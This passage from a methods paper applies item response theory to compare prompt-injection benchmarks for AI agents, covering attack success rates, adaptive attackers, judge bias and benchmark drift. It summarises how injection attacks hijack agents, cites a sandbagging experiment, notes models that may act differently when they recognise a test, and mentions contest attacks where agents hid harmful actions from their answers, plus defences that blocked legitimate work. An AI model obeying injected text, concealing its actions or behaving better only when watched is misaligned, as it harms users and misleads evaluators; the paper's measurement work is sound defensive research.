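| τ, AgentDojo and AgentHarm | – | −0.24 | 0.24 |
| τ, AgentDojo and InjecAgent | – | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| τ, AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench | −0.53 | −0.54 | 0.54 |

The printed scores give a W of 0.15, not 0.10. Rounding changes W too little to explain the difference, which may come from how Li and colleagues ranked tied models.

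Reversing the column makes all six correlations between benchmarks positive and lowers the p-value for the four rankings together to about 0.06, or 0.01 with the correction for ties. The claim that the benchmarks agree no better than chance would then no longer hold.

The reversed scores are not strong evidence of agreement either. Much of the agreement comes from Grok, which, with the scores reversed, would be the least safe of the eleven models on all four benchmarks. The other ten models all tie on InjecAgent, so only three benchmarks can rank them. Those three give W = 0.46 (p is about 0.2), compared with an average of 0.33 for random rankings.

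Anyone with access to one of the three models at 100% could settle the question by running only a few dozen cases and checking whether the attacker's emails and payments went out.

### Injection benchmarks with models in common

The best available comparison of two injection benchmarks comes from *On Task, Off Track*, which ran seven models on AgentDojo and AgentDyn. According to *Heads of Security* (2026), AgentDyn uses the same software as AgentDojo but has three new environments, for shopping, GitHub and daily life. *On Task, Off Track* uses fixed-target attacks, which have a set goal, and near-target attacks, which aim for an outcome close to the user's own task. The ASRs below count only cases where the agent reached the injected text, with one attempt per case.

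| Model | AgentDojo, fixed | AgentDyn, fixed | AgentDojo, near-target | AgentDyn, near-target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign | 1.6% | 4.2% | 9.6% | 15.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 1.1% | 13.7% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.0% | 1.0% | 5.4% | 8.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.7% | 0.0% | 3.4% | 6.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.7% | 0.0% | 13.1% | 16.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2.2% | 1.0% | 16.4% | 17.0% |
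| Kimi K3 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 6.2% | 14.7% |

The near-target columns are for attacks that try to make the agent produce an incorrect result.

The two benchmarks' rankings have a τ of only 0.27 with fixed targets, but 0.71 with near-target attacks. The models and environments are the same, so the obvious explanation for the low τ is a floor effect. Most of the fixed-target ASRs represent zero, one or two successes, so a single extra success could move a model several places.

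The near-target results also allow a trial link between AgentDojo and AgentDyn. On the logit scale, results on the two benchmarks have an ordinary correlation of 0.87, about the minimum Dorans proposed for a concordance, but with seven models the 95% interval runs from 0.35 to 0.98. Attacks on AgentDyn are on average 0.43 logits harder to resist, so an ASR of 10% on AgentDojo corresponds to about 15% on AgentDyn.

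Kimi K3 fits this shift worst. The shift converts its 6.2% ASR on AgentDojo to 9% on AgentDyn, but its actual ASR there was 14.7%. The printed percentages imply about 100 AgentDyn cases per model, so Kimi's true rate could be anywhere from 9% to 23%. Across all seven models, the departures from a constant shift are no larger than sampling error would produce. The data are compatible with a Rasch link but too imprecise to rule out different logit units on the two benchmarks. The models' logits are spread only about two-thirds as widely on AgentDyn as on AgentDojo.

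This is an easy case for linking, because the two benchmarks share their software and *On Task, Off Track* used the same kinds of attack on both. Changing the attacker's aim within AgentDojo altered the model ranking at least as much as changing the benchmark did. ASRs ranged from 1.4% to 5.7% for near-target attacks that seek a harmful outcome, and the AgentDojo ranking under these attacks had a τ of 0.49 with the ranking under attacks that seek an incorrect outcome.

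The correlations calculated from these studies are:

| Source | Models | Comparison | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Up to 12 | Different application areas of AgentDojo | 0.76 to 0.92 |
| Li and colleagues | 12 | AgentDojo and InjecAgent | −0.25 as printed, 0.25 if reversed |
| *On Task, Off Track* | 7 | AgentDojo and AgentDyn, fixed targets | 0.27 |
| *On Task, Off Track* | 7 | AgentDojo and AgentDyn, near targets | 0.71 |

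Other studies use several injection benchmarks but too few models for a useful ranking. *Heads of Security* tests defences on AgentDojo, AgentDyn and WASP, but with only two base models, GPT-OSS-20B and Llama 3.3 70B. Counting each combination of model and defence as a separate system gives more systems to rank, but those built on the same model share its weaknesses.

*Meta-SecAlign* tests its Llama models on AgentDojo, InjecAgent and WASP, but adds an extra system prompt only on AgentDojo, because the prompt makes the models much better at the ordinary tasks. The system tested on AgentDojo therefore differs from the one tested on the other two benchmarks, even when the model is the same.

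*AgentDyn* (2026), which introduced the benchmark of that name, compares GPT-4o with and without defences on AgentDyn and AgentDojo. Under attack, the undefended agent completed about half its ordinary tasks on each. On AgentDojo, most defended agents still completed more than half. On AgentDyn, all the defended GPT-4o agents completed far fewer tasks than the undefended one, and most had very low ASRs because their defences also blocked legitimate work. A link between the benchmarks based on undefended agents could therefore be misleading for defended ones, since a defence may lower the ASR on AgentDyn partly by stopping the agent from doing anything.

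Even two implementations of one benchmark can give different results. GPT-4o had an ASR of 47.7% on AgentDojo's original leaderboard and 31.4% in Inspect, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 7.3% and 8.5%. The models rank in the same order, but the gap between them shrinks from about 2.4 logits to 1.6. Inspect handles the tool calls itself and also uses a later version of the tasks, so the software may not be the only cause of the difference.

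### Noise, floors or different skills

A low correlation between two benchmarks can come from noise due to too few cases, a floor or ceiling that hides real differences, or the benchmarks measuring different skills. Only the last of these would rule out a common scale.

Noise lowers the correlation between two benchmarks, multiplying it by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Excluding Grok, the models that completed AgentHarm in Li and colleagues' study scored between 4% and 20%. With 50 tasks per model, sampling error alone would produce more than half of that variation, so AgentHarm's reliability for these models is only about 0.4. Even a perfectly reliable benchmark of the same skill would then be expected to have a correlation of only about 0.65 with AgentHarm. Evaluators can measure noise directly by splitting each benchmark into random halves and checking how well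 the halves agree. For injection benchmarks, all cases with the same attacker goal should go in the same half, because goals shared across halves would inflate the agreement.

Testing only a few models also makes τ noisy. For two unrelated benchmarks, 95% of τ values fall within about ±0.62 with seven models, ±0.43 with twelve and ±0.25 with thirty. The rise in τ from 0.27 to 0.71 in *On Task, Off Track* could therefore be partly due to chance.

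Adding cases is a slow way to reduce a floor effect, because even 1,000 cases produce only about five successes at a true ASR of 0.5%. Stronger attacks or more attempts per case work better, because they move the ASRs towards the middle of the range. If two benchmarks then agree, the floor effect was probably hiding the agreement, as the near-target results suggest. But a stronger attack may also test something new. To check for this, evaluators should include some of the same attacks at several strengths and see whether the models keep their order where the strengths overlap.

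If each benchmark's scores are internally consistent and spread out, but the two benchmarks still rank the models differently, they probably measure different skills. There is some evidence that Agent Security Bench and AgentDojo measure different skills. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) tested the effect of putting threatening words in a tool's name. This changed the ASR substantially on Agent Security Bench, where the attacker supplies a malicious tool. On AgentDojo, where attackers misuse ordinary tools, renaming the tool the attack needed changed the ASR by only −0.5 percentage points (95% interval −3.7 to 2.5). A model that has learned to avoid suspicious-looking tools would therefore gain much more on Agent Security Bench.

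Benchmarks also differ in their mix of attacks. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) merged 20 public datasets into more than 440,000 attack instructions and classified thousands of them by how they influence a model, for example by faking the source of the text or by giving the model a reason to comply. It found that widely used agent benchmarks cover only some of these methods, and that contestants in LLMail-Inject favoured methods the benchmarks rarely include. Two models with different weaknesses could easily swap ranks when the mix changes.

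Evaluators would have to change one part of a benchmark at a time to find out which difference matters. They could run InjecAgent's attacker goals in AgentDojo's environments with AgentDojo's wording, then change only the wording, then only the success check. They should also give every model the attacker's task as an open request, to distinguish models that resist the attack from those that can't do the task. If the models' ranking changes only when the success check changes, evaluators may be able to fix the disagreement by rescoring existing runs.

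*The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) has a suitable design for such a study. It runs 13 models from six providers on the same four areas of AgentDojo, with two routes of attack and identical scoring rules. About 30 models would be better. Debenedetti and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a full set of 629 attacks on GPT-4o cost about $35, so testing 30 models at that price would cost roughly $1,000 per benchmark.

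## Experiments that change the attacker, the defence or the scoring

Item response models treat an attack as a fixed item and assume that a system's chance of withstanding it rises with a single ability. Experiments that change one part of a test and keep the rest the same can check both assumptions. If a change makes the attacks one logit harder for every system, the common scale is unharmed, because the shift k between two benchmarks absorbs the change. A change that affects some systems more than others distorts the scale, and correcting the distortion requires a richer model and more data.

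### Repeated attempts

Gray Swan AI, a security company, has run two large public contests in which people try to make AI agents misbehave. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on the first, in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%. The published overall attack success rate (ASR) is higher, at 12.7%, because it divides by user sessions instead of attempts.

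The second contest covered only indirect injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports about 272,000 attempts by 464 people on 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final answer. Attack success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

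These rates look low, but attackers can try again. If each attempt independently succeeds 5% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The effect in logits depends on the system:

| ASR with one attempt | ASR with 20 independent attempts | Difference in logits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 9.5% | 3.0 |
| 5% | 64% | 3.5 |
| 20% | 98.8% | 5.8 |

Allowing 20 attempts therefore stretches the scale as well as shifting it, and weak systems lose the most. A Rasch model can't fit both budgets exactly by changing the difficulty of the attacks. However, there is a scale on which the effect is the same for every system:

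ln(−ln P(withstands n attempts)) = ln(−ln P(withstands one attempt)) + ln n

Allowing 20 attempts shifts every system by ln 20, or 3.0, on this scale. To use the scale, evaluators only need to record how many attempts they made before the first success.

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but the results of the second contest contradict this. Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts, of which about 60 succeeded. If those successes had been spread at random over the 37 scenarios in the main contest, they would have reached about 30 scenarios, but they reached only 13. Participants chose their own targets and could reuse whatever worked, which may explain part of this. Some scenarios were probably also much harder than others. If half the scenarios have a 10% chance per attempt and the other half have none, the average is 5%, but at least one of 20 attempts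 succeeds in 44% of scenarios, compared with 64% if every scenario has a 5% chance. An analyst should therefore fit the formula to each scenario separately, not to the average.

A large attack budget can also make models impossible to rank by removing the differences between their scores. The organisers of the first contest turned 4,700 of its successful attacks into a benchmark with 44 target behaviours and ran it on 19 models. With one attack per behaviour, models broke the rules on 20% to 60% of behaviours. Within 10 to 100 attacks, most models broke the rules on nearly all behaviours.

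### Attackers that learn

Attempts are not independent if the attacker learns from failures. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) reports 945 battles across 21 scenarios, in which Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked one another and themselves. The defender started afresh in each round, while the attacker could see earlier rounds. In the first round, 0% to 1% of attacks succeeded. Within 15 rounds, the attack success rate reached 7.9% against Opus, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini.

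A control experiment on three scenarios tested whether attackers win by learning from their earlier attempts or just by making many attempts. Attackers that could see their earlier attempts won 13 of 36 battles, while attackers that also had 15 attempts but could not see the earlier ones won none of 36.

An attacker that adapts to each defence changes the test items, so each defender faces a different test. Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful attack sequences to measure how specific they were to the defender they were found against. The sequences worked again in 67% of trials against the original defender but in only 12% against the other two. The difference is about 2.7 logits, so a benchmark built from attacks found against one model would make that model look much weaker than the others.

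*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) explains that developers usually designed and tested the baseline defences against fixed, handwritten injections, and that skilled attackers can get around these defences. It adds that a model trained on known attacks may not withstand new ones, even in the same scenario. In IRT terms, a defence tuned to fixed attacks raises θ on the published items, but an adaptive attacker replaces those items with harder ones.

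One repair is to give each attacking program, at a fixed budget, its own parameter:

logit P(withstands) = θ_defender − b_scenario − c_attacker

This is a many-facet model with the attacker as one of the facets. Each attacker must face several of the same defenders in several of the same scenarios, as in the experiment by Jain and colleagues. A new attacker can then be placed on the scale without facing every defender.

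But the model assumes that an attacker is equally strong against every target. In the same experiment, the three attackers together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best single attacker, using three times the budget. Their successful inputs overlapped only partly, so the attackers seem to differ in what they find as well as in strength. The result also depends on the attacker's budget. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model withstood 87% of attacks when the attacker could make 150 queries, but only 66% at the largest budget. A benchmark that reports one of these rates without the budget can't be linked to other benchmarks.

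### Opposite weaknesses

If systems differ mainly in one kind of resistance, an attack that beats a strong system should usually beat a weak one too. The contests largely support this. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks against all 13 models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, succeeded 0% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 1% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first contest showed a similar asymmetry.

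This is some of the best evidence for a single scale of resistance to injection, but the selection of attacks complicates it. Every attack in the set had worked at least once, and many failed when rerun against the same model. The calibration should include only the reruns, because including the original successes would overestimate how well the attacks work against the models they came from.

The order of the models also changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest ASR in the contest, but on the fixed set it resisted more attacks (55%) than Qwen3 VL (47%) or Amazon's Nova 1 Premier (49%). Part of the reason may be that Gemini was unusually vulnerable when operating a computer through screenshots. Its ASR was 16.2% there and 8.9% when it called tools, whereas across all models computer use had the lower ASR.

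Jain and colleagues found a sharper reversal when they reran selected scenarios with 60 battles per defender:

| Scenario | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting a password | 63% | 23% | 20% |
| Rejecting a forged review score | 0% | 2% | 78% |

The percentages are attack success rates (ASRs). These scenarios were chosen because their first results looked unusual, which tends to exaggerate differences, but the reversal also appeared in a separate replication with three attackers. No single θ can reproduce the reversal, and neither can a facet model, because making a scenario harder for everyone doesn't change the ranking.

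*Multidimensional* IRT gives each system several abilities. With two, the model is

P(withstands) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d)))

Here θ₁ could be skill at protecting secrets and θ₂ resistance to false authority. An item's a₁ and a₂ set how much it depends on each skill, and d sets its overall difficulty. The password scenario would have a₂ near zero, and the forged-score scenario a₁ near zero. If the other a in each scenario is 1 and d = 0, Opus has θ₁ = −0.5 and Gemini has θ₁ = 1.4. Gemini has θ₂ = −1.3, while Opus's θ₂ has only a lower bound because Opus withstood every false-authority attack.

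This repair needs many attacks and many systems. Each resistance needs its own attacks, so if it takes 100 well-matched attacks to estimate one resistance to within 0.2 logits, it takes about 200 to estimate two. If the true correlation between the two resistances is 0.5, an estimate of it from 30 systems has a standard error of about 0.14, even if each resistance is measured perfectly.

Linking also becomes harder. If the analyst decides in advance which items measure which ability, each ability can be linked separately, with its own m, k and anchors. If the software has to infer the abilities from the data, it can also rotate them, so a link between two benchmarks takes six numbers instead of two. In either case, a benchmark without false-authority attacks doesn't measure θ₂. The output is a profile for each system, which may not yield a ranking.

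### Obeying an attack and completing it

Even a single attack can depend on two abilities, because a successful attacker needs an agent that is both obedient and competent. Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *WASP*, attribute the wide gap between the benchmark's intermediate and end-to-end ASRs mainly to agents' lack of ability, which they call "security through incompetence". Their results for agents without an added defensive prompt include:

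| Model and scaffold | Began to obey | Completed the attack | Completed, as a share of those begun |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, VisualWebArena | 34.5% | 2.4% | 7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, tool calling | 53.6% | 0.0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, VisualWebArena (text) | 32.1% | 1.2% | 4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, desktop control | 58.3% | 6.0% | 10% |
| OpenAI o1, tool calling | 85.7% | 16.7% | 19% |

The last column is approximate because a language model judged whether an agent had begun to obey, while fixed rules checked whether it had finished. Still, GPT-4o-mini obeyed more often in the tool-calling scaffold, even though its full ASR fell to zero. Ranking the two scaffolds by full ASR would favour the one in which the agent was easier to hijack.

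Suppose agent A obeys 80% of injections and completes the injected task in 20% of those cases, while agent B obeys 20% and completes 90%. Their ASRs are 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% and 0.2 × 0.9 = 18%. A looks slightly safer, although it obeys four times as often. If A became as competent as B without becoming more resistant, its ASR would rise to 72%.

A two-part model separates these abilities:

P(attack succeeds) = P(obeys) × P(completes once it obeys)

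P(obeys) = 1 / (1 + exp(θ − b))

P(completes once it obeys) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(c − d)))

Here θ is still the agent's resistance and b the strength of the attack. The agent's competence is c, and d is now the difficulty of the attacker's task. With b = d = 0, agent A has θ = −1.4 and c = −1.4, while B has θ = 1.4 and c = 2.2. Both abilities are now consistent with the agents' behaviour.

Evaluators can't get these estimates from final outcomes alone, because an agent that obeys 20% of injections and completes 80% of those also has an ASR of 16%. They need to log whether the agent took a first step towards the attacker's goal. They can also estimate c by giving the agent the attacker's task openly, as AgentDojo allows. That estimate is imperfect, since an agent may refuse an openly harmful request or find a task harder when it starts it partway through another. Resistant systems also provide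 little data on how often they complete the injected tasks they take up. A system that obeys 2% of 949 attacks leaves 19 runs, and a completion rate of 50% estimated from 19 runs has a standard error of 11 percentage points.

Some agents never reach the first step because they don't see the attack. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) notes that an agent can finish one of WASP's ordinary tasks, commenting on a GitLab issue, without reading the description that contains the injection. The paper modifies the task so that the right comment depends on the description. A complete model would therefore add a third factor, the chance that the agent reads the injected text, which evaluators can calculate from the logs.

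### Grading the outcome

With a yes/no score, a deleted draft also counts the same as a leaked contract. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) grades the worst action an agent takes on a scale from 0 (no harm) to 6 (a chain of increasingly harmful actions). The levels in between depend on whether the user can undo the action, whether it affects other people, and whether it gives someone new access.

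Graded and yes/no scores gave different results for the same runs in AgentDojo's office area. Without a defence, GPT-4o mini completed a harmful action in 70% of episodes, while AgentDojo's own check recorded a successful attack in 48%. Some attacker goals had two parts, so an agent could do harm without the check recording a success. A filter that removed dangerous tools cut the attack success rate from 40% to 0%, but in one of 55 episodes an action still reached the attacker through a tool that the filter had left in place.

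Owiredu-Ashley also reports that a defence that marks untrusted text lowered the ASR from 48% to 40%, while the number of episodes at the two highest levels rose from one to three. With 50 episodes in each condition, chance could easily produce both changes, but a real trade-off of this kind would be important.

The *graded response model* extends IRT to ordered outcomes like these:

P(severity ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(a(θ − t_k)))

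Each level k has its own threshold t_k, which is lower for more severe outcomes. Suppose a = 1 and the thresholds are 1 for any harm, 0 for harm to other people and −2 for giving the attacker access. A system with θ = 1 has a 50% chance of doing some harm, a 27% chance of harming others and a 5% chance of giving access. At θ = 2, the chances are 27%, 12% and 2%. Each run gives more information than a pass or fail would, which helps when evaluators can do only a few runs.

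The graded response model needs enough outcomes at every severity level, though. In Owiredu-Ashley's study, three of the four AI models never did any harm without a defence, and the top levels had only a handful of episodes, so an analyst would have to merge the seven levels into perhaps three. The attacker's goal also limits how severe the harm can be. An attack that only aims to delete a file can't reach the levels for harm to other people, so the thresholds have to vary between goals. And if a defence really did prevent mild harm while increasing severe harm, the graded response model would not fit, because it assumes that a higher θ makes every level of harm less likely.

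Some outcomes differ in kind more than in severity. *Weighing the Envelope* (Han, 2026) uses a four-way split from earlier work: the model refuses, it delivers part of the harmful content, the surrounding software (the scaffold) blocks the action, or the attack succeeds. A normal ASR counts both the model's refusals and the scaffold's blocks as resistance. Analysts can separate them by modelling first whether the model refused and then, if it didn't, whether the scaffold stopped the action, with a separate ability for each step. This requires logs of blocked actions and enough cases without a refusal to test the scaffold.

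Han's results show that the rate of full success can miss many data leaks. When the user's task required the malicious tool, a warning label sharply reduced that rate, but 76.1% of runs still leaked data locally.

### Changing the judge

Many of these scores come from a language model that reads the agent's response and decides whether the attack worked. Replacing this judge can change the ASR even if the agent stays the same. *MUSE* (2026) compared two judges on 190 chat responses. GPT-4o labelled 12.1% of them as compliant with a harmful request and GPT-5.2 labelled 4.7%, a difference of about 1 logit. In all 14 disagreements over compliance, GPT-4o was the judge that labelled the response compliant.

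A facet model can handle a consistent difference like this by giving each judge j a leniency λ_j:

logit P(judge j records a success) = b − θ + λ_j

If one judge scores a whole benchmark, its leniency becomes part of the items' difficulty, and linking the benchmark to another one corrects for it. Comparing raw ASRs from different judges would still be misleading.

Random false alarms distort the results more. Suppose a judge catches every successful attack but also wrongly flags 5% of failed ones. Systems with true ASRs of 0.5% and 2% then appear to have ASRs of 5.5% and 6.9%, which shrinks the difference between them from 1.4 logits to 0.25. An IRT model can include a false-alarm rate, but the rate is hard to estimate precisely enough. If people checked 200 failed attacks, the estimate would still have a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, as large as the difference between the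 systems' true ASRs. Having people check the few cases that the judge flags is more efficient.

Judges can also favour particular models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study in which a rule-based judge gave an ASR of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%. A single leniency term per judge can't explain why the two models change order. The item response model needs a separate term for each combination of judge and system, and only human labels can show which judge is closer to the truth.

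Studies disagree about how serious this problem is. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges on 6,442 human-verified responses to attacks and found that they were only slightly better than chance on average and overestimated attack success. *Membrane* (2026) replayed all 14,584 judge calls behind its main results with a model from another family and found that the choice of judge mattered little. But two judges can agree because they make the same mistakes. In Owiredu-Ashley's study, three leading models agreed closely with each other and with a rule-based score, yet all three missed every chain of escalating actions.

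Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) show in *Rating the Raters* how to look for such mistakes with a many-facet Rasch model. Nine language models rated social media comments for hatefulness, using the same ten questions as more than 11,000 earlier human raters. The Rasch model has separate parameters for the comment, the question, the rater and the response category. The human and AI scales put the comments in a similar order (correlation 0.92), but the AI raters required much stronger language before they agreed that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence. Their response categories for those questions were also out of order, even though the AI raters often agreed with each other. If the same happened with attacks, changing the judge might preserve the ranking of agents but change the distances between them.

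Another possible check is whether a judge is consistent. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) give a judge the same texts but slightly alter the instructions by adding typos, line breaks or synonyms. Their graded response model estimates one quality for each text and separate thresholds for each version of the instructions. They compare the judge with people only if its measurements vary by less than 10% between versions and at least 70% of the variation in estimated quality is real. The comparison with people is essential because a judge that is consistently wrong would pass the consistency check.

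The data for all these models are relatively easy to collect because several judges can score the same saved transcripts, without running any agents again. Each judge should see transcripts from every system, and people should score a sample from each system. Evaluators don't need language-model judges where a program can check the final state of a bank account or inbox.

### Scaffolds, defences and compute

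The largest controlled comparison of scaffolds used chat safety benchmarks, not injection attacks. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave six models the same questions directly and through three scaffolds, for a total of 60,112 scored evaluations. Two scaffolds changed average safety by less than 2 percentage points. The third, which splits a question into parts for separate model calls, lowered it by 7.3 points.

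The effect varied widely between models, which the averages do not show. On questions that test whether a model flatters the user, the third scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. It had removed the answer options from most model calls, which effectively turned multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones. A scaffold can therefore change the test item as well as the system being tested. Gringras found that this change of format alone could shift safety scores by 5 to 20 points.

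Scaffolds designed for defence have larger effects. In a contest that Jain and colleagues ran on a single open-weight model, ASRs differed by 26.5 points between the defensive scaffolds that participants submitted. In a separate experiment, adding one paragraph that told the defender to trust the original task over later additions cut the ASR from 41% to 26% across six scenarios. It eliminated all 23 successful attacks in two scenarios about false authority. In the password scenario, 18 of 45 attacks succeeded both with and without the paragraph.

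The effect of a defence can depend on the model too. Han found that the warning label on the malicious tool reduced the share of runs in which the model didn't refuse from 90.6% to 9.4%. When the agent's memory contained false reassurances about the tool, the share rose to 61.7%. The label could still outweigh the memory with a GLM model, but the memory outweighed the label with DeepSeek and MiniMax models.

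Splitting a system's resistance into a model part and a defence part, as suggested for AgentDojo, can capture these effects if the equation also allows for combinations:

θ_system = θ_model + δ_defence + u_model,defence

The new term, u, is how much better or worse the defence works on a particular model than on average. To estimate u, evaluators have to run each defence on each model of interest. With ten models and four defences, they would have to test 50 systems, including the ten undefended models. They can't detect a reversal like the one between Opus and Llama 4 from an average δ estimated on other models. If a defence works on only some types of attack, they also need to estimate a separate δ for each type.

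*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* found that minor changes in a web page or its context often doubled the ASR. How much doubling adds in logits depends on the starting ASR. It adds 0.9 logits from 13%, the ASR of GPT-5 on that benchmark, and 2.1 from 43%, the ASR of DeepSeek-R1.

Computing power affects what an agent can do once an attacker has hijacked it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven capability benchmarks with much larger token budgets than usual. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added an average of 11.7 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, raising it from 16 million to 30 million added only 0.3 points. Newer models usually scored higher at large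 budgets, so a small budget can understate the gap between generations.

None of these seven benchmarks measures resistance to attacks, but the same budgets would apply to agents under attack. More tokens could help an agent complete the attacker's task or notice the attack. In the contests, extra reasoning had only small effects on resistance. Of the attacks Dziemian and colleagues reran, 35% succeeded against Kimi K2 without reasoning and 30% with it. In the first contest, reasoning helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly and made almost no difference for OpenAI's o3-mini.

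A tight token limit can lower the ASR by itself. *Heads of Security* stops any run that exceeds 12,288 tokens and counts both the user's task and the attacker's task as failed, so an agent that runs out of tokens halfway through an attack looks resistant. Evaluators can avoid this by recording such runs as a separate outcome. To put results from different budgets on one scale, they would need to run the same systems at several budgets and let competence, and possibly resistance, change with the logarithm of the budget. Since newer models benefit more from larger budgets, each system needs its own slope, which takes at least three budgets per system to estimate and check.

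### When a model recognises a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. The closest evidence is the sandbagging experiment by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, but its prompts both mentioned a test and asked chat models to be cautious. The 1.69-logit rise in θ shows how far a model's behaviour can change, but the request for caution may have caused most of it. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much behaviour changes when a model works out for itself that it is in a test.

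Results from the Gray Swan contests suggest that realism may matter, but not in a simple way. The organisers built the coding scenarios from real transcripts, and these scenarios had the lowest ASR, at 2.5% compared with 4.8% for tool use. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios may look more like safety training data. Attacker goals also differed between scenarios, so the effect of realism can't be separated from the effect of the task.

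An experiment could separate them by running each attack in two versions, one with obvious signs of a test, such as placeholder names and empty inboxes, and one without. The model would then include a term for recognition:

logit P(withstands) = θ_system − b_item + r_system × (looks like a test)

If r is the same for every system, linking still works, although all the ASRs understate the risk in real use. If newer models recognise tests more often, r will vary. Suppose two systems both have an ASR of 22% in real use, but one gains 1.7 logits of resistance when it recognises a test and the other gains nothing. Their measured ASRs would be 5% and 22%. An ordinary IRT model would put them 1.7 logits apart, even though they are equally resistant in real use. Adding more attacks of the same artificial kind would make that estimate more precise but would not correct it.

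## Repeated measurement: drift in attacks and systems

A scale for agent security has to work across rounds of testing, because developers keep releasing new models and evaluators keep revising their benchmarks. Anchors can link these rounds only if their difficulty stays the same. Psychometricians call a change in an item's difficulty or discrimination over time *item parameter drift*. Public attacks are especially prone to it because developers can train new models to resist them.

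### A fall in reading scores that came from the test

NAEP's 1986 reading results are the best-known warning from school testing. From 1984 to 1986, scores fell sharply for 17-year-olds, fell less for 9-year-olds, and rose slightly for 13-year-olds. Haertel (2016) recounts in *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments* that the drop among 17-year-olds was too large to be credible and that NAEP withheld the results.

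Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988), in *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control. They suspected changes in the test itself but could not estimate the effect of those changes from the existing data. Rothman (1988), in *NAEP’s ‘Anomaly’ Blamed on Changes In Test’s Design*, reported that a review panel found that pupils had taken the 1986 test 22 days earlier in the year and had answered more background questions. One panel member, the reading researcher Jeanne Chall, disagreed, arguing that the decline was real and reflected changes in teaching, such as a move away from phonics.

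NAEP tested pupils again in 1988 to check whether the large drop in its 1986 reading results was real. *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990) concluded that reading had declined only slightly between 1984 and 1986 and had recovered by 1988, according to *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990). The large drop probably arose because NAEP had asked the 1984 questions in a different context in 1986. Haertel explains that questions had moved to other places in the booklets and that neighbouring questions affected one another. NAEP's *Context Effects* adds time pressure to the causes and warns that such changes can cause unacceptably large errors when measuring small differences over time.

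An attack can change in the same way even when its wording is identical. For example, an evaluator might move the poisoned email from first to tenth in the inbox, or reduce the number of steps the agent may take.

NAEP's staff became suspicious because a nation's reading ability rarely changes that much in two years. Haertel, who chaired the panel, rejected curriculum changes as the main cause because they don't happen that fast. AI models do change that fast, so most people would find a sudden fall in attack success rate (ASR) plausible, and a similar error in an agent benchmark could easily go unnoticed.

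### The error in the link

PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, repeats some questions from round to round and holds their item parameters at the earlier values. The OECD's *PISA 2022 Technical Report* (2023) lists three sources of error in its comparisons: the sample of pupils, the limited reliability of the test, and the link between rounds. To estimate the third, the *linking error*, analysts work out each country's average for the same round under two different calibrations and see how far the averages differ:

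linking error = √( Σ_g (mean_g,1 − mean_g,2)² / G )

Here G is the number of countries, and mean_g,1 and mean_g,2 are country g's averages under the two calibrations. PISA uses a variant that limits the influence of unusual countries.

Even a small linking error can matter. According to the OECD, the average mathematics score across OECD countries had never changed by more than 4 points between consecutive rounds before 2022. A linking error of 2 points would by itself give a margin of about ±4 points, as large as any of those changes.

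An evaluator could use the same formula with agents in place of countries. Suppose a new agent appears 0.5 logits more resistant than its predecessor, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.1. Without a linking error, the difference has a standard error of 0.14 and looks convincing. A linking error of 0.3 raises that standard error to 0.33, and the improvement could easily be due to chance. Running more attacks from the same two benchmarks would reduce the 0.14 but not the linking error.

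The formula misses drift that affects everyone equally. PISA's analysts align the two calibrations so that their differences average zero across countries, which leaves only the movements of countries relative to one another. If every developer trained on the same public attacks and every agent gained exactly 1 logit on them, the formula would give a linking error of zero.

### Old attacks on newer models

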